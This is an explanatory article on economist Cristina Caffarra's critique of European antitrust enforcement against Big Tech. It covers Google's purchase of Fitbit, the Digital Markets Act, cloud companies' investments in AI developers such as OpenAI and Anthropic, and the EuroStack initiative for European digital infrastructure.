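# Cristina Caffarra on AI market concentration, Big Tech power and EuroStack

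## Caffarra's career, Google's purchase of Fitbit and her case against European antitrust enforcement

Cristina Caffarra is a competition economist who worked for about 25 years as an expert in European merger and antitrust cases. She then became a prominent critic of how Europe enforces its competition rules against Big Tech, meaning Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta (Facebook until 2021). She argues that European authorities let these companies buy too many smaller ones, brought cases too slowly to change anything, and then put too much faith in regulation while Europe built little technology of its own. She now chairs the EuroStack initiative, an industry-led campaign for European digital infrastructure.

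Caffarra took her doctorate in economics at Oxford, according to an OECD biography, and made her career in consulting. She led the European competition practice of the consultancy CRA from 2006 to 2022, with more than 100 economists under her, according to her contributor profile at ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. In July 2022 she founded the European practice of another consultancy, Keystone, and she left in 2023. She is an honorary professor at University College London. She also co-founded the competition policy network of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists whose website, VoxEU, published much of her writing on technology companies.

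### Whom she worked for

Consulting economists in this field work for companies that want a deal approved, for rivals that want it blocked, and sometimes for authorities. In *Business Models, Incentives, and Theories of Harm* (2019), Caffarra disclosed that she had advised opponents of Google in the Android case and other matters, and had also advised Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Uber and News Corp. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call with Dr. Cristina Caffarra* (2022), she listed work against Google and Facebook for private clients and governments, and recent work for Amazon, Apple, Uber and Microsoft. She told Parramore, in *Top Antitrust Expert*, that the government work included advising a group of US state attorneys general who began investigating Google in 2019. According to Tech Policy Press' *Cristina Caffarra*, she advised no client on complying with the EU's new digital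 rules. In a late 2025 essay, Caffarra wrote that she had not actively consulted for anyone since 2023.

She makes a point of disclosing all this. On the 2022 call she said that economic evidence in competition cases had become a form of advocacy "that pretends to be scientific and objective". She told Parramore that economists had found out how much money they could make by giving lawyers useful narratives, and that "we sold our soul". By that standard, her own arguments deserve some scepticism from anyone who knows her clients. The large technology firms she advised mostly earn money by charging customers, while the two she worked against earn it from advertising, and according to her best-known theory, advertising-funded companies pose the most danger. This match between her theory and her clients' interests does not make the theory wrong, and anyone can check its logic.

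### "Follow the money"

Merger control is an authority's power to review a deal and block it or attach conditions. To object, the authority needs a theory of harm, an explanation of how the deal would damage competition. One such theory is that Google would buy a watchmaker and then make rival watches work badly with Android phones, so that people switch to its own watch. Google's size alone is not a theory of harm. Authorities have mostly tested such theories under the consumer welfare approach, judging conduct and mergers mainly by their effect on consumers, usually through price, output and quality. Search and maps are free to users, so an authority has to look for the harm elsewhere, in weaker privacy, poorer service or more expensive advertising.

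The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that sets rules of conduct in advance for large platforms designated as gatekeepers, whereas antitrust cases deal with conduct after the fact. Hausfeld's *The EU Digital Markets Act* gives the main thresholds as revenue above €7.5 billion or a market value above €75 billion, plus at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. In September 2023 the European Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance (TikTok's owner).

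Caffarra's method for finding theories of harm starts from revenue. She set it out in the paper "Follow the Money" in August 2019, and in a shorter version that October. An analyst asks how a platform earns its income, works out what conduct is profitable given that source of income, and only then looks for harm.

Caffarra identified many competition concerns with a company that gives its service away and sells advertising. No newcomer can undercut a price of zero. Every extra piece of user data is valuable to the company, so it has reason to hoard data and lower privacy standards. It also gains by keeping users away from specialist sites that might grow into rivals, and by owning each stage of the trade between advertiser and publisher. Microsoft's cloud business, by contrast, charges its customers, and they limit what it may do with their data.

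She gave Parramore the example of batteries. Amazon earns a margin if a shopper picks Amazon's own battery and a commission if the shopper picks a Duracell. If it pushes a bad battery of its own, it may lose a returning customer, so favouring its own products (self-preferencing) is not automatically profitable. An advertising-funded site, by contrast, earns only by steering traffic to itself. A flat ban on self-preferencing therefore catches different conduct at different companies. Caffarra wanted regulators to inspect the algorithm rather than take Amazon's word for its good behaviour.

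The method's weakness is that companies change how they make money, so an analysis based on last year's revenue can go out of date during a single investigation. Caffarra noted in 2019 that Amazon's advertising business was already around half the size of Facebook's in the United States, and that Apple was moving from devices towards services.

The same paper called for more cases alleging exploitative abuse. Most antitrust cases allege exclusion, in which a dominant company drives out rivals. Exploitation means imposing excessive prices or unfair terms on people who have nowhere else to go, and Caffarra wanted the category to cover businesses that depend on a platform as well as final consumers. Publishers, for instance, complained that they had to adopt a Google page format to appear in the news carousel above the search results, and that the format gave Google data about their readers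 that they did not get themselves. Such terms can count as harm even if no rival search engine suffers. Caffarra had no settled answer to the harder question of when a commission, such as Apple's 30%, becomes excessive.

### Google's purchase of Fitbit

Google announced in 2019 that it would buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion. The two companies sold mostly different products, and authorities had long treated such deals as harmless. In September 2020 seventeen economists, including Bourreau and Caffarra, objected to the deal in a CEPR policy paper, *Google/Fitbit will monetise health data and harm consumers*. None of them was consulting for a party to the deal, though CRA, Caffarra's firm at the time, had a client that opposed Google in the matter.

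The economists argued that Google could combine a tracker's constant stream of signals, such as heart rate and sleep, with what it already knew from searches, locations and app use. The obvious use was advertising, and Google offered early on not to use Fitbit data for that. The economists thought the promise too weak. They argued that if Google could match health to browsing habits for even some Fitbit users, it could predict the health of billions of people who never owned one.

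The economists worried more about insurance. To take an invented example, suppose half of all customers cost an insurer €600 a year and half cost €1,400, but insurers can't tell them apart and charge everyone about €1,000. If one company learns to tell them apart, it can offer the healthy half a policy at €950 and keep €350 on each. The other insurers are left with customers who cost €1,400, and must charge that much or leave the market. If many companies had the same data, competition would push the healthy customers' price down towards €600. But the economists argued that no other company had data as good as Google's, so the gain would go to Google or to the insurers who bought its analysis.

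The last steps concern rivals. Google could sell Fitbits below cost and recover the money elsewhere. It could also weaken the link between Android phones and other makers' watches, or demand those makers' health data in exchange for a good link. Control of watch software would also protect Google's position in phones, because watches might become a new way to get onto the internet.

Bourreau and colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence. They pointed to Google's many health ventures and to a new theoretical model of such mergers. In that model, the merged company uses personalised prices to take the value that personalisation creates, but stronger competition for some customers can offset the harm, at least for a time.

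Press reports that September listed the remedies under discussion: a ten-year ban on using Fitbit health data for online advertising, access to the data for other watchmakers if users agreed, and continued access to Android. The economists replied that none of these would stop Google from combining the data for use in insurance, and that someone would have to police them all constantly. They wanted the Commission to block the deal, but it cleared the purchase with conditions in December 2020.

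Régibeau (2021), the Commission's chief competition economist, defended the clearance in a personal capacity in *Why I agree with the Google-Fitbit decision*. He noted that Fitbit had fallen to between 5% and 10% of smartwatch sales and was up for sale. He argued that health data were not scarce, and he found no measure of what Fitbit's data would add to Google's advertising. He conceded that Google could degrade rivals' access to Android and that its incentive to do so was hard to calculate, which is why the Commission secured a ten-year commitment to keep the connection open. On insurance, he questioned why more information should be harmful, since it could mean better treatment and fairer rates. If society dislikes pricing insurance by health, he argued, it should forbid the practice for every company, not only for Google through a merger decision.

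That last point is his best. In the example above, the sick end up paying €1,400 even if ten companies share the data, and only a law on insurance pricing prevents that. But his point does not answer the worry about one company keeping the gains. On that question, the two sides disagree mostly about what to do when nobody has numbers. The Commission must show that harm is more likely than not, and Régibeau thought a prohibition on this evidence would have been "an abuse of power". Caffarra replied, in effect, that if regulators must prove future harm in a market that barely exists, they will clear nearly every deal of this kind.

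Google completed the purchase in January 2021 and built Fitbit's tracking into its Pixel Watch, which it launched in 2022. The Android commitment runs until about the start of 2031. The insurance prediction is hard for outsiders to check because only the person who receives a personalised offer sees it.

### Building or buying

Régibeau had also argued that blocking the deal would achieve little, because Google would have entered the market later anyway. Caffarra had already made the opposite argument, that a deal removes the buyer as a future competitor if it would otherwise have built its own product.

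She made the case with the economists Gregory Crawford and Tommaso Valletti in *How tech rolls*, published by VoxEU in May 2020. In a killer acquisition, a company buys a start-up to suppress a product that threatens its own. In a reverse killer acquisition, the buyer drops its own effort to build a competing product. For example, a payments company might be halfway through developing a card reader for small shops when a start-up already sells a good one. If the company finishes its reader, shops will have two competing products to choose from. If it instead buys the start-up and moves its engineers to other work, shops will have only one. Because the start-up's reader is still on sale, competition appears unchanged on paper.

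The three authors thought this was much more common than outright killing. They counted nearly 500 acquisitions by the five Big Tech companies since 2010, of which authorities had reviewed very few. They answered the usual defence, that a second project only duplicates the first, by citing a long line of research which found that companies work harder at new products when someone may overtake them. They conceded that an authority can rarely know whether both projects would have succeeded. They proposed moving the burden of proof, so that a dominant company would have to show why its purchase benefits consumers.

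Bishop and Lewis (2021), in *How Merger Control Rolls*, replied for the rival consultancy RBB that the argument was weak and unsubstantiated, and that authorities should keep judging deals case by case. The evidence since then has been mixed. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, found that a substantial share of the products that tech giants bought were later discontinued. That fits a worry about lost products, but the theory concerns what happens to the buyer's own project, which outsiders seldom see. A US court did look inside one company, Meta, when the Federal Trade Commission tried to stop it from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app. Caffarra had some involvement in the case and described it to Parramore as having features of a reverse killer. In early 2023 a federal judge refused to halt the deal because the agency had not shown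 a reasonable probability that Meta would have entered the market by itself.

The VoxEU article mentions Fitbit as an example, but the case fits only partly. Google later sold its own watch using Fitbit's technology. Without the deal, there might have been two separate efforts instead of one, though Fitbit was struggling and might not have survived.

### "Translating" the Digital Markets Act

The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, the same month it cleared Google's purchase of Fitbit. Within weeks, Caffarra and Fiona Scott Morton, an American competition economist, published what they called a translation of the proposal. They observed that the draft's obligations read like a list of old antitrust cases with the names removed, and they identified the cases (Caffarra and Scott Morton, 2021).

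| Obligation in the draft | Company they matched to it |
|---|---|
| Do not combine personal data across services | Facebook, Google |
| Let sellers offer other prices on other sites | Amazon, online travel agencies |
| Let app makers sell to users outside the store | Apple |
| Do not use sellers' private data to compete with them | Amazon, perhaps Google |
| Do not rank your own products more favourably | Google, Amazon, Apple |

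They complained that the draft applied every rule to every gatekeeper without explaining how. They wanted the obligations organised by business model, with advertising-funded services, marketplaces, and operating systems and app stores considered separately. They preferred the United Kingdom's plan for the regulator to write rules for each company. They also pointed out that the DMA obliged gatekeepers to inform the Commission of planned deals but gave it no new power to stop them, so another deal like Google's purchase of Fitbit could go through.

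Both authors listed Amazon and Apple among their clients, and tailored rules give a company more to argue about than fixed ones. They themselves praised the numerical thresholds for cutting short arguments over which companies are gatekeepers. The final law kept a common list, but the Commission has since had to do some tailoring. Brussels Signal's *EU tech law struggles to cope with Big Tech behemoths* (2025) describes two decisions that specify how Apple must comply, including how it must open its phones to other makers' devices.

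### The record under Vestager and Ribera

In 2019 Caffarra still thought that authorities should use antitrust law more boldly and saw no reason to rely on regulation instead. By 2022 she had given up on that approach. Margrethe Vestager, competition commissioner from 2014 to 2024, had brought more cases against Big Tech than anyone. Caffarra thought the cases deserving and the theory of harm in Google Shopping, the best known of them, a good one, but she objected to the choice of target and the time enforcement took. The Commission began looking at Google's treatment of rival shopping sites in 2010. During that investigation, Google extended its search monopoly from desktop computers to phones, and the Commission opened its Android case only in 2015. She thought the later cases against Amazon and Apple were badly framed.

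Remedies were the other failure. When the Commission finds an infringement, it usually orders the company to stop and not to do anything equivalent, and the company decides how to comply. Caffarra told The Capitol Forum that Google could no longer tie its app store to its search engine, but knew "100 different things" that might have much the same effect. The Commission then has to notice the problem, object and wait for the company to change its approach. On the same call, she predicted that the DMA would make platforms treat dependent businesses more fairly but would not disperse the platforms' power.

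Caffarra became more critical after Teresa Ribera took over in December 2024. At a Brussels conference in May 2025, Caffarra said the cases had achieved "absolutely nothing". In her late-2025 essay, she accused the authority of neglecting digital enforcement to avoid upsetting the US administration, while it spent months modelling the merger of the snack makers Mars and Kellanova only to clear it unconditionally. GRIP's *IAPP EU Data Protection Congress 2025* reports a keynote in which she called the whole era of European antitrust enforcement a failure and told Europe to build instead.

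"Absolutely nothing" is too strong. A month before Caffarra said it, the Commission had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. Tech Policy Press' *Reviewing European Antitrust Activity in 2025* recounts how the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology later in 2025, despite American threats of trade retaliation. The Commission also kept open the possibility of a break-up. In September 2024 the EU's highest court had upheld the older Google Shopping decision and its fine of about €2.4 billion. But the same month it ruled that the Commission could not review small deals such as Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test company Grail. Caffarra had counted the Commission's earlier win in that case as a hopeful sign.

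On remedies, Ribera prefers negotiated commitments because they bring quicker results, and Perkins Coie's *DG Competition's Tech Enforcement Practices* notes that the Commission can shape the details of a company's conduct far more through negotiation than after a prohibition. This answers Caffarra's complaint about Android fairly directly, provided the Commission is willing to reject a bad offer. Corlin (2026), in *EU Competition chief defends 'discreet' handling of big tech cases*, reports Ribera defending quiet dialogue with the companies. By the spring of 2026 she was calling the EU's tech rules a "success story", in a Politico interview quoted in Daring Fireball's *Teresa Ribera Visited the U.S. and No One Noticed* (2026). Vestager was more modest when she left office, judging her tenure only "partly successful", according to The Irish Times' *Margrethe Vestager, the world’s pioneering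 tech cop, is making her exit* (2024).

Fines and court wins show that the Commission can still act against American companies, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone has gained ground on Google or Apple, which is what Caffarra cares about. IAI, an Italian research institute, counted seven non-compliance proceedings under the DMA and two fines. In a further case, the Commission had prepared a substantial fine against Google but had not issued it. That case concerns whether Google favours its own services, including shopping, in search results, which is much the same conduct that the Commission began investigating in 2010.

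## Partnerships between Big Tech and AI developers

In early 2024 Caffarra turned to artificial intelligence, where she expected the authorities to repeat their mistakes. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had invested billions of dollars in the start-ups OpenAI and Anthropic without buying them, and the deals had gone ahead without a formal merger review. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, an essay published on 7 February, Caffarra (2024) argued that such investments would extend the power of today's largest technology companies to AI.

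### The stack

She described the AI industry as a vertical stack, in which the output of one layer is the input of the next. Foundation models are upstream. These are large models trained on broad data, and many products run on them. Training one takes specialised chips, data and a lot of compute (processing power, usually rented from a cloud provider), all scarce and expensive. Applications, such as customer-service chatbots, are downstream, and she expected a very large number of companies to sell them.

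Caffarra thought it would be a mistake for regulators to take comfort from competition downstream. Suppose fifty companies sell tools for drafting contracts, and all fifty license a model from one of three suppliers. Competition among the fifty pushes their prices down towards cost, but it doesn't lower the model fee, which is part of that cost. A supplier that also sells a drafting tool has a reason to charge the fifty more or give them worse service. Caffarra compared downstream companies to energy retailers that need someone else's network to reach their customers.

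Caffarra's larger worry was timing. The arrival of a new technology gives newcomers a rare chance to displace large companies. This time the large companies were building their own models and investing in the most successful start-ups, so they stood to gain whichever won. She noted that in 2023 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together far outspent all other venture investors in AI.

Caffarra's earlier "follow the money" argument had made Microsoft look less worrying than companies that depend on advertising. By 2024 she was looking first at what companies own, and Microsoft was her main example. She had advised Microsoft and Amazon, so her clients' interests do not explain the change.

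Caffarra wrote that the companies' best defence so far was that AI needs assets and cash, and they have both. She predicted that they would hire consulting economists to produce a more elaborate one. Charles River Associates, her former firm, went on to advise Microsoft in the UK inquiry, according to the firm's *CMA closes its merger inquiry into the Microsoft/OpenAI partnership*.

Margrethe Vestager, then still competition commissioner, made a simpler case for the deals that September. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (Vestager, 2024), she said that partnerships give developers components they need and that she considered them pro-competitive in principle, though exclusive rights could entrench a large company's position. Caffarra instead compared OpenAI under Microsoft's influence with an OpenAI that had raised the same money from investors with no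 technology business to protect. But if nobody else would have provided $10 billion and the computers, the realistic alternative was a smaller OpenAI, and Vestager's view looks better.

### Six possible harms

Caffarra gave Microsoft's investments in OpenAI as $1 billion in 2019, $1 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The 2021 figure looks too low. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority later investigated the partnership, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) puts the three investments at $13 billion in total, which leaves $2 billion for 2021.

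That decision is one of two good sources of evidence on the harms she feared. The other comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which on 25 January 2024 ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their deals. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), takes no position on whether anyone broke the law.

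Caffarra listed six possible harms, beginning with leverage. An investor that controls something a start-up needs may use it to steer the start-up's strategy. The evidence supports her on this point. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of compute for years, and the CMA concluded that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement also made it harder for OpenAI to work with some companies that used other clouds.

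She also worried that an investor with early access to new models and plans could prepare its own products sooner. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. FTC staff found that the cloud companies received, to varying degrees, their partners' intellectual property, financial data and customer usage figures, and could use this information to build competing products.

There is less evidence of discrimination, meaning worse terms for the investor's rivals. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though the company seems to have built its product on OpenAI's models anyway. Microsoft appears to have been content when Apple wanted to put ChatGPT features into its devices.

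Her fourth concern was the loss of potential competition. The investor might keep the start-up from growing into a rival, or slow its own research because it already had a stake in someone else's, as in a reverse killer acquisition. Neither has obviously happened. OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT in August 2023 that Microsoft said was aimed at its own customers, and Microsoft kept developing models. Her fifth concern was that the investor might steer innovation. There is little sign that Microsoft did so, since the CMA found that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue.

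The last item was ecosystem advantages. Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into Windows, Bing and its office software, and did. A rival with an equally good model but no operating system could not do the same. But Caffarra conceded that a competitive advantage is not an antitrust violation, and many customers may simply find the combined product useful.

The FTC staff also described what they called circular spending, in which the developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and requires the start-up to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's servers (invented figures). The investor then risks much less than $4 billion, and the start-up's engineers build everything around one company's machines. A pension fund investing $4 billion couldn't reduce its risk this way, because it doesn't sell cloud services.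 By January 2025, according to public statements and press reports that the FTC collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

### Why merger control did not catch the deals

An authority can review a deal only if the deal meets legal tests, usually of control and size. Caffarra wrote that the companies had "deliberately lawyered" the investments to remain minority stakes without formal control.

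UK law allows a review when one company gains material influence over another, and again if that influence grows into control. The CMA decided that Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI began in 2019. It saw no reason to investigate at the time because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and it later became too late to do so. After that, it could review the partnership only if Microsoft's influence had grown into control. In December 2023 the CMA began examining whether this had happened, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft helped bring about his return within days.

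In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It gave weight to changes the companies had announced that January, which let OpenAI obtain more compute elsewhere. It said it had made no finding on whether the partnership harmed competition. Critics quoted in the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* linked the outcome to the changed political climate.

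Germany's competition authority had run into the same problem in 2023. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* explains that Microsoft gained its influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest, when OpenAI did too little business in Germany for merger control to apply. By 2023 OpenAI was doing enough business there, but the authority could not show that Microsoft's influence had deepened. The European Commission can review an investment as a merger only if the investor gains control, a higher bar than in Germany or the UK, and it decided in the summer of 2024 that Microsoft had not gained control. By then it had begun examining the industry under its rules on abuse of dominance instead, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

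These outcomes support Caffarra's complaint about the rules, whatever one thinks of the partnership. A large company can acquire influence over a start-up that is still too small to attract attention, and then invest ten times as much without triggering a review. Caffarra (2024) described Microsoft's defence in similar terms in *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, a follow-up published in October. She was equally annoyed by the CMA's decision on Amazon and Anthropic. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any market was below 25%.

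### Hiring the team

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and almost all the other staff of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Inflection continued to exist as a company. Lawyers call this kind of deal an acqui-hire. Caffarra put the price at $650 million and noted that Inflection had raised $1.3 billion only months earlier. ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* reports that Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept the same year.

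Three European authorities saw through the form of the Inflection deal, and none of them stopped it:

- The UK authority treated it as a merger and cleared it in September 2024. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* describes Pi as a weak competitor that had failed to build a lasting base of users.
- The European Commission (2024) also considered it a merger, but one below the EU's thresholds. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case anyway, then withdrew after the court ruling on Illumina and Grail that month.
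- The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) calls it a de facto takeover, and explains that too few Germans used Pi for the authority to review it.

Caffarra called the British decision especially sad reading. She thought that measuring a young company's present market share would never reveal a problem, and that authorities should ask who controls the key inputs. Her criticism is a little unfair to the CMA, which also looked at Inflection's unreleased products and found that competitors could easily copy them. The authorities' findings are still useful for later cases, because a company can no longer assume, at least in the UK and Germany, that hiring a whole team will keep it out of merger control.

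### Her remedies

Caffarra wanted companies to disclose all their partnerships in full and to keep doing so, because the balance of power inside a partnership changes over time. She did not want to ban partnerships, but where a deal turned out to be a "merger in all but name", she wanted authorities to impose conditions at the very least. They could, for instance, require the investor or its partner to deal with other companies or to treat them equally. They could also forbid a margin squeeze, in which a supplier charges rivals so much for an input that they cannot match its own prices. She also raised the possibility of treating foundation models, or some of their inputs, as common carriers, like a railway that must take every customer's freight on the same terms.

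Caffarra called the DMA "a fragile tool" and did not expect it to do this. The Commission was struggling to change the behaviour of existing gatekeepers and had not designated any cloud service. She also doubted that any rule would arrive in time to break up power over the inputs, though non-discrimination rules might keep that power from spreading into applications. She had more hope for Germany, whose competition authority can act against large platforms without first proving dominance in a particular market.

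In the October follow-up she went further and proposed a new theory of harm, the "weaponization of scaled complements". On this theory, a company does harm by pooling chips, compute and data to occupy a new market before anyone else can. The same description fits a company that uses its data centres to offer a better product at a lower price, so an authority that took the theory to court would still need a way to tell harmful combinations from useful ones. Caffarra's own 2019 method might have helped, but she was now impatient with economists who wanted a specific mechanism, and argued that Big Tech's record justified treating it differently.

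The partnership inquiries produced no remedies in any of these jurisdictions. In the United States, the FTC's study led to a report, whose significance under the Trump administration Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) judged uncertain. By mid-2026 several authorities were pursuing cases about companies' conduct instead. Brazil's competition authority imposed a daily fine on Meta for refusing to open WhatsApp to rival chatbots, but a court suspended the fine. Turkey's authority opened a case about the same conduct. Truth on the Market's *Act First, Learn Later* criticizes such early intervention because the agencies mostly acted before any final decision had established harm. The complaint against Meta resembles Caffarra's worry about discrimination, except that the bottleneck is a messaging app rather than a model.

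### Extinction risk as an industry story

Caffarra's essay opens with six "narratives" that she thought had turned the public debate about AI into a cacophony.

| Who tells it | The story, as she caricatured it |
|---|---|
| Industry insiders and some prominent inventors | Superintelligence is coming and could go rogue, so regulate us |
| Ethicists and academics | The real dangers are inequality, discrimination and disinformation |
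| Start-ups, their funders and lobbyists | The technology is young, so leave it alone |
| Big Tech executives | Only we have the scale, and if you stop us China will win |
| AI companies' scientists and founders | Our mission is pure, but we need a lot of money |
| Publishers and other owners of content | You trained your models on our work, so pay us |

Caffarra apologised to anyone who felt caricatured, but ended by rejecting the first story: "We are not facing extinction from AI, but a form of Groundhog Day." She presented the extinction warning as one that comes from people inside the industry and invites regulation. The EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, regulates applications according to their risk and does not deal with market power, so a company could comply with it and still own the chips, the cloud and the model.

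This is the weakest part of the essay, because she gave no argument against the danger. Many of the people who warn of it have no stake in these companies. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for example, are university professors, and both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Catastrophic risk and concentrated power can also both be real, and concentration may worsen the risk, since a few companies racing each other have a reason to neglect safety. Her suspicion does support the narrower point that safety rules with high fixed costs are easier for Google to bear than for a start-up, so anyone drafting them should check how they affect newcomers.

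### Did the "usual suspects" win?

Caffarra thought Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were on course to dominate AI, "at least in the medium term". By late 2026 the three leading developers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only Google was on her list, though Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also build models.

Caffarra was more accurate about money and compute. OpenAI has found other backers, including SoftBank and Nvidia, and in January 2025 it announced the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. But it remained closely tied to Microsoft. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's restructured business and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. The next month Anthropic, which already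 had Amazon and Google as investors, added Microsoft and committed to buy $30 billion of its cloud services.

A single supplier cannot easily put pressure on a developer that has several, so the fear that each investor would neutralise the start-up it backed looks overstated. But most of the suppliers are still the companies Caffarra named, and they profit from the start-ups' success as well as from their own products.

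Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also test her argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one called R1 in January 2025. Caffarra has made no known statement about DeepSeek, but three months before the release she cited research by Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker to argue that the industry's obsession with scale has no technical justification and mainly protects the largest cloud providers. European start-ups drew a similar lesson from R1. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, the French developer Mistral took it as proof that smaller models needing far less compute were viable.

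That argument fits poorly with the rest of her case. If a small company can build a good model cheaply, controlling chips and cloud services does little to keep competitors out, and regulators have less to fix. If it can't, Big Tech is partly right to boast that only it has the necessary scale.

By late 2026 Chinese developers had the best open-weight models, some months behind the leading American ones. These models limit what the American leaders can charge for anything but their newest capabilities, because customers who can manage with slightly older ones have an alternative. They do much less to reduce the power of the companies that supply compute, since anyone who downloads a model still needs machines to run it on, and many will rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, pointed out that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips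 and Meta's research. Some Europeans are also wary of Chinese models for reasons other than price. Küsters, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, accepts that they are cheap and almost as powerful as American ones, but warns that Europe's choice of partner will decide basic questions of security.

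## The EuroStack initiative and its demand to buy European

When DeepSeek released R1, Caffarra was already campaigning for EuroStack, her project for European digital infrastructure. The "stack" runs from chips and cables through cloud services to software and AI. The name comes from India Stack, a set of software for identity, payments and data exchange that Indian companies build their own services on.

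### How the initiative began

The project started with a conference at the European Parliament on 24 September 2024. In *European Digital Sovereignty is an Industrial Project*, a mid-2025 post, Caffarra named her fellow organisers: Francesca Bria, a technology policy specialist; Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal; the Green MEP Alexandra Geese; and Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative MEP Axel Voss.

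The speakers agreed that Europe had to build as well as regulate, according to *Euro Stack Conference notes (sept. 2024)*, published on the software entrepreneur Stéfane Fermigier's website that November. They differed on how to do it. Bria suggested an independent public corporation modelled on the BBC or the European Central Bank. Voss wanted ten times as much public money. Francesco Bonfiglio, who had led an earlier European cloud project called Gaia-X, wanted existing providers to sell their services jointly.

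On 10 January 2025, Berjon, Caffarra and colleagues (2025) pitched the idea in *#EuroStack*. They reported that European cloud companies' share of their home market had fallen from 26% in 2017 to 10%, and proposed linking existing European suppliers into networks rather than building a new giant. Two letters to the Commission followed. The first, EuroStack's *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* (2025), was sent on 14 March. It had nearly 100 signatories, including Airbus and Dassault Systèmes, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *European industry demands EuroStack to power EU competitiveness*. In the second, on 6 May, EuroStack (2025) reported more than 200 signatories and attached a white paper by chief executives and others from the industry. The white paper was built around the slogan "Buy European, Sell European, Fund European".

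The initiative has since become a non-profit foundation, with Fermigier on the board. According to its website, *Building Europe's digital future*, it has more than 500 signatories. Caffarra says nobody pays her for this work.

### The €300 billion report and the split

A month after the pitch, Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) published *EuroStack*, a much longer study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. All six people named on the pitch appear in the study's credits, Caffarra as one of 20 reviewers, so the two groups started out close. Bria and her co-authors wanted a common European system in seven layers, from raw materials to AI. Their principles included treating data as a common good and strengthening democracy.

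CEPS's *A bold proposal to build the 'EuroStack'* (2025), written by contributors to the report, describes a fund for the EuroStack of about €300 billion over ten years, drawn from EU and national budgets, philanthropy and private investors. It could start with €10 billion for demonstration projects. The contributors considered the €300 billion reasonable compared with the American CHIPS Act, which by their figures put €280 billion into a single layer of the stack.

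Caffarra thinks the number did real damage. In *Again*, an essay from around the turn of 2026, she wrote that industry recoiled from it and opponents used it as evidence that EuroStack was unaffordable. In July 2026, she called the figure an understatement in *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don't Help Europe* (Caffarra, 2026) and said the plan behind it was a non-starter because nobody in Europe could run it.

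The pitch Caffarra had co-written was closer to Bria's report than this suggests. It promised public value and European governance, and asked the Commission for strategic direction and substantial funding. The March letter still called for a sovereign infrastructure fund. The camps differ partly because she later changed her mind. By July 2026 she was writing that the motive was "value capture and growth" and that EuroStack "must be a private initiative or bust".

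The camps also quarrelled over the name. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, had worked on the pitch. In *Unveiling EuroStack*, his association then presented its own webinars and a planned product catalogue as part of EuroStack. Caffarra listed the original organisers in a mid-2025 post and wrote that anyone else claiming to be a founder "is making things up". Cliffipedia, a copy of Wikipedia, reports a controversy between her and Toffaletti over the trademark, but this is weak evidence of a legal dispute.

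### Why build instead of regulate

Caffarra argues that regulation has done little to change Big Tech's conduct and could not have created a European supplier. She asks whether pursuing Google over its search engine gave Europe a cloud provider of its own. A supplier needs a product, customers and finance, and a fine on Google provides none of these.

Berjon and colleagues were more careful and still considered antitrust and regulation necessary, because even good messaging apps will fail if everyone is already on WhatsApp and users of other apps can't message them there. The same reasoning applies to cloud services. Caffarra herself blames the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) for winning customers with cheap introductory deals and then locking them in. If lock-in is a large part of the problem, rules that make it easier to leave would help European suppliers too. Her answer is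 that customers have nowhere to go yet. That is fair for a complete package of services, but less so for basic storage, which several European companies already sell.

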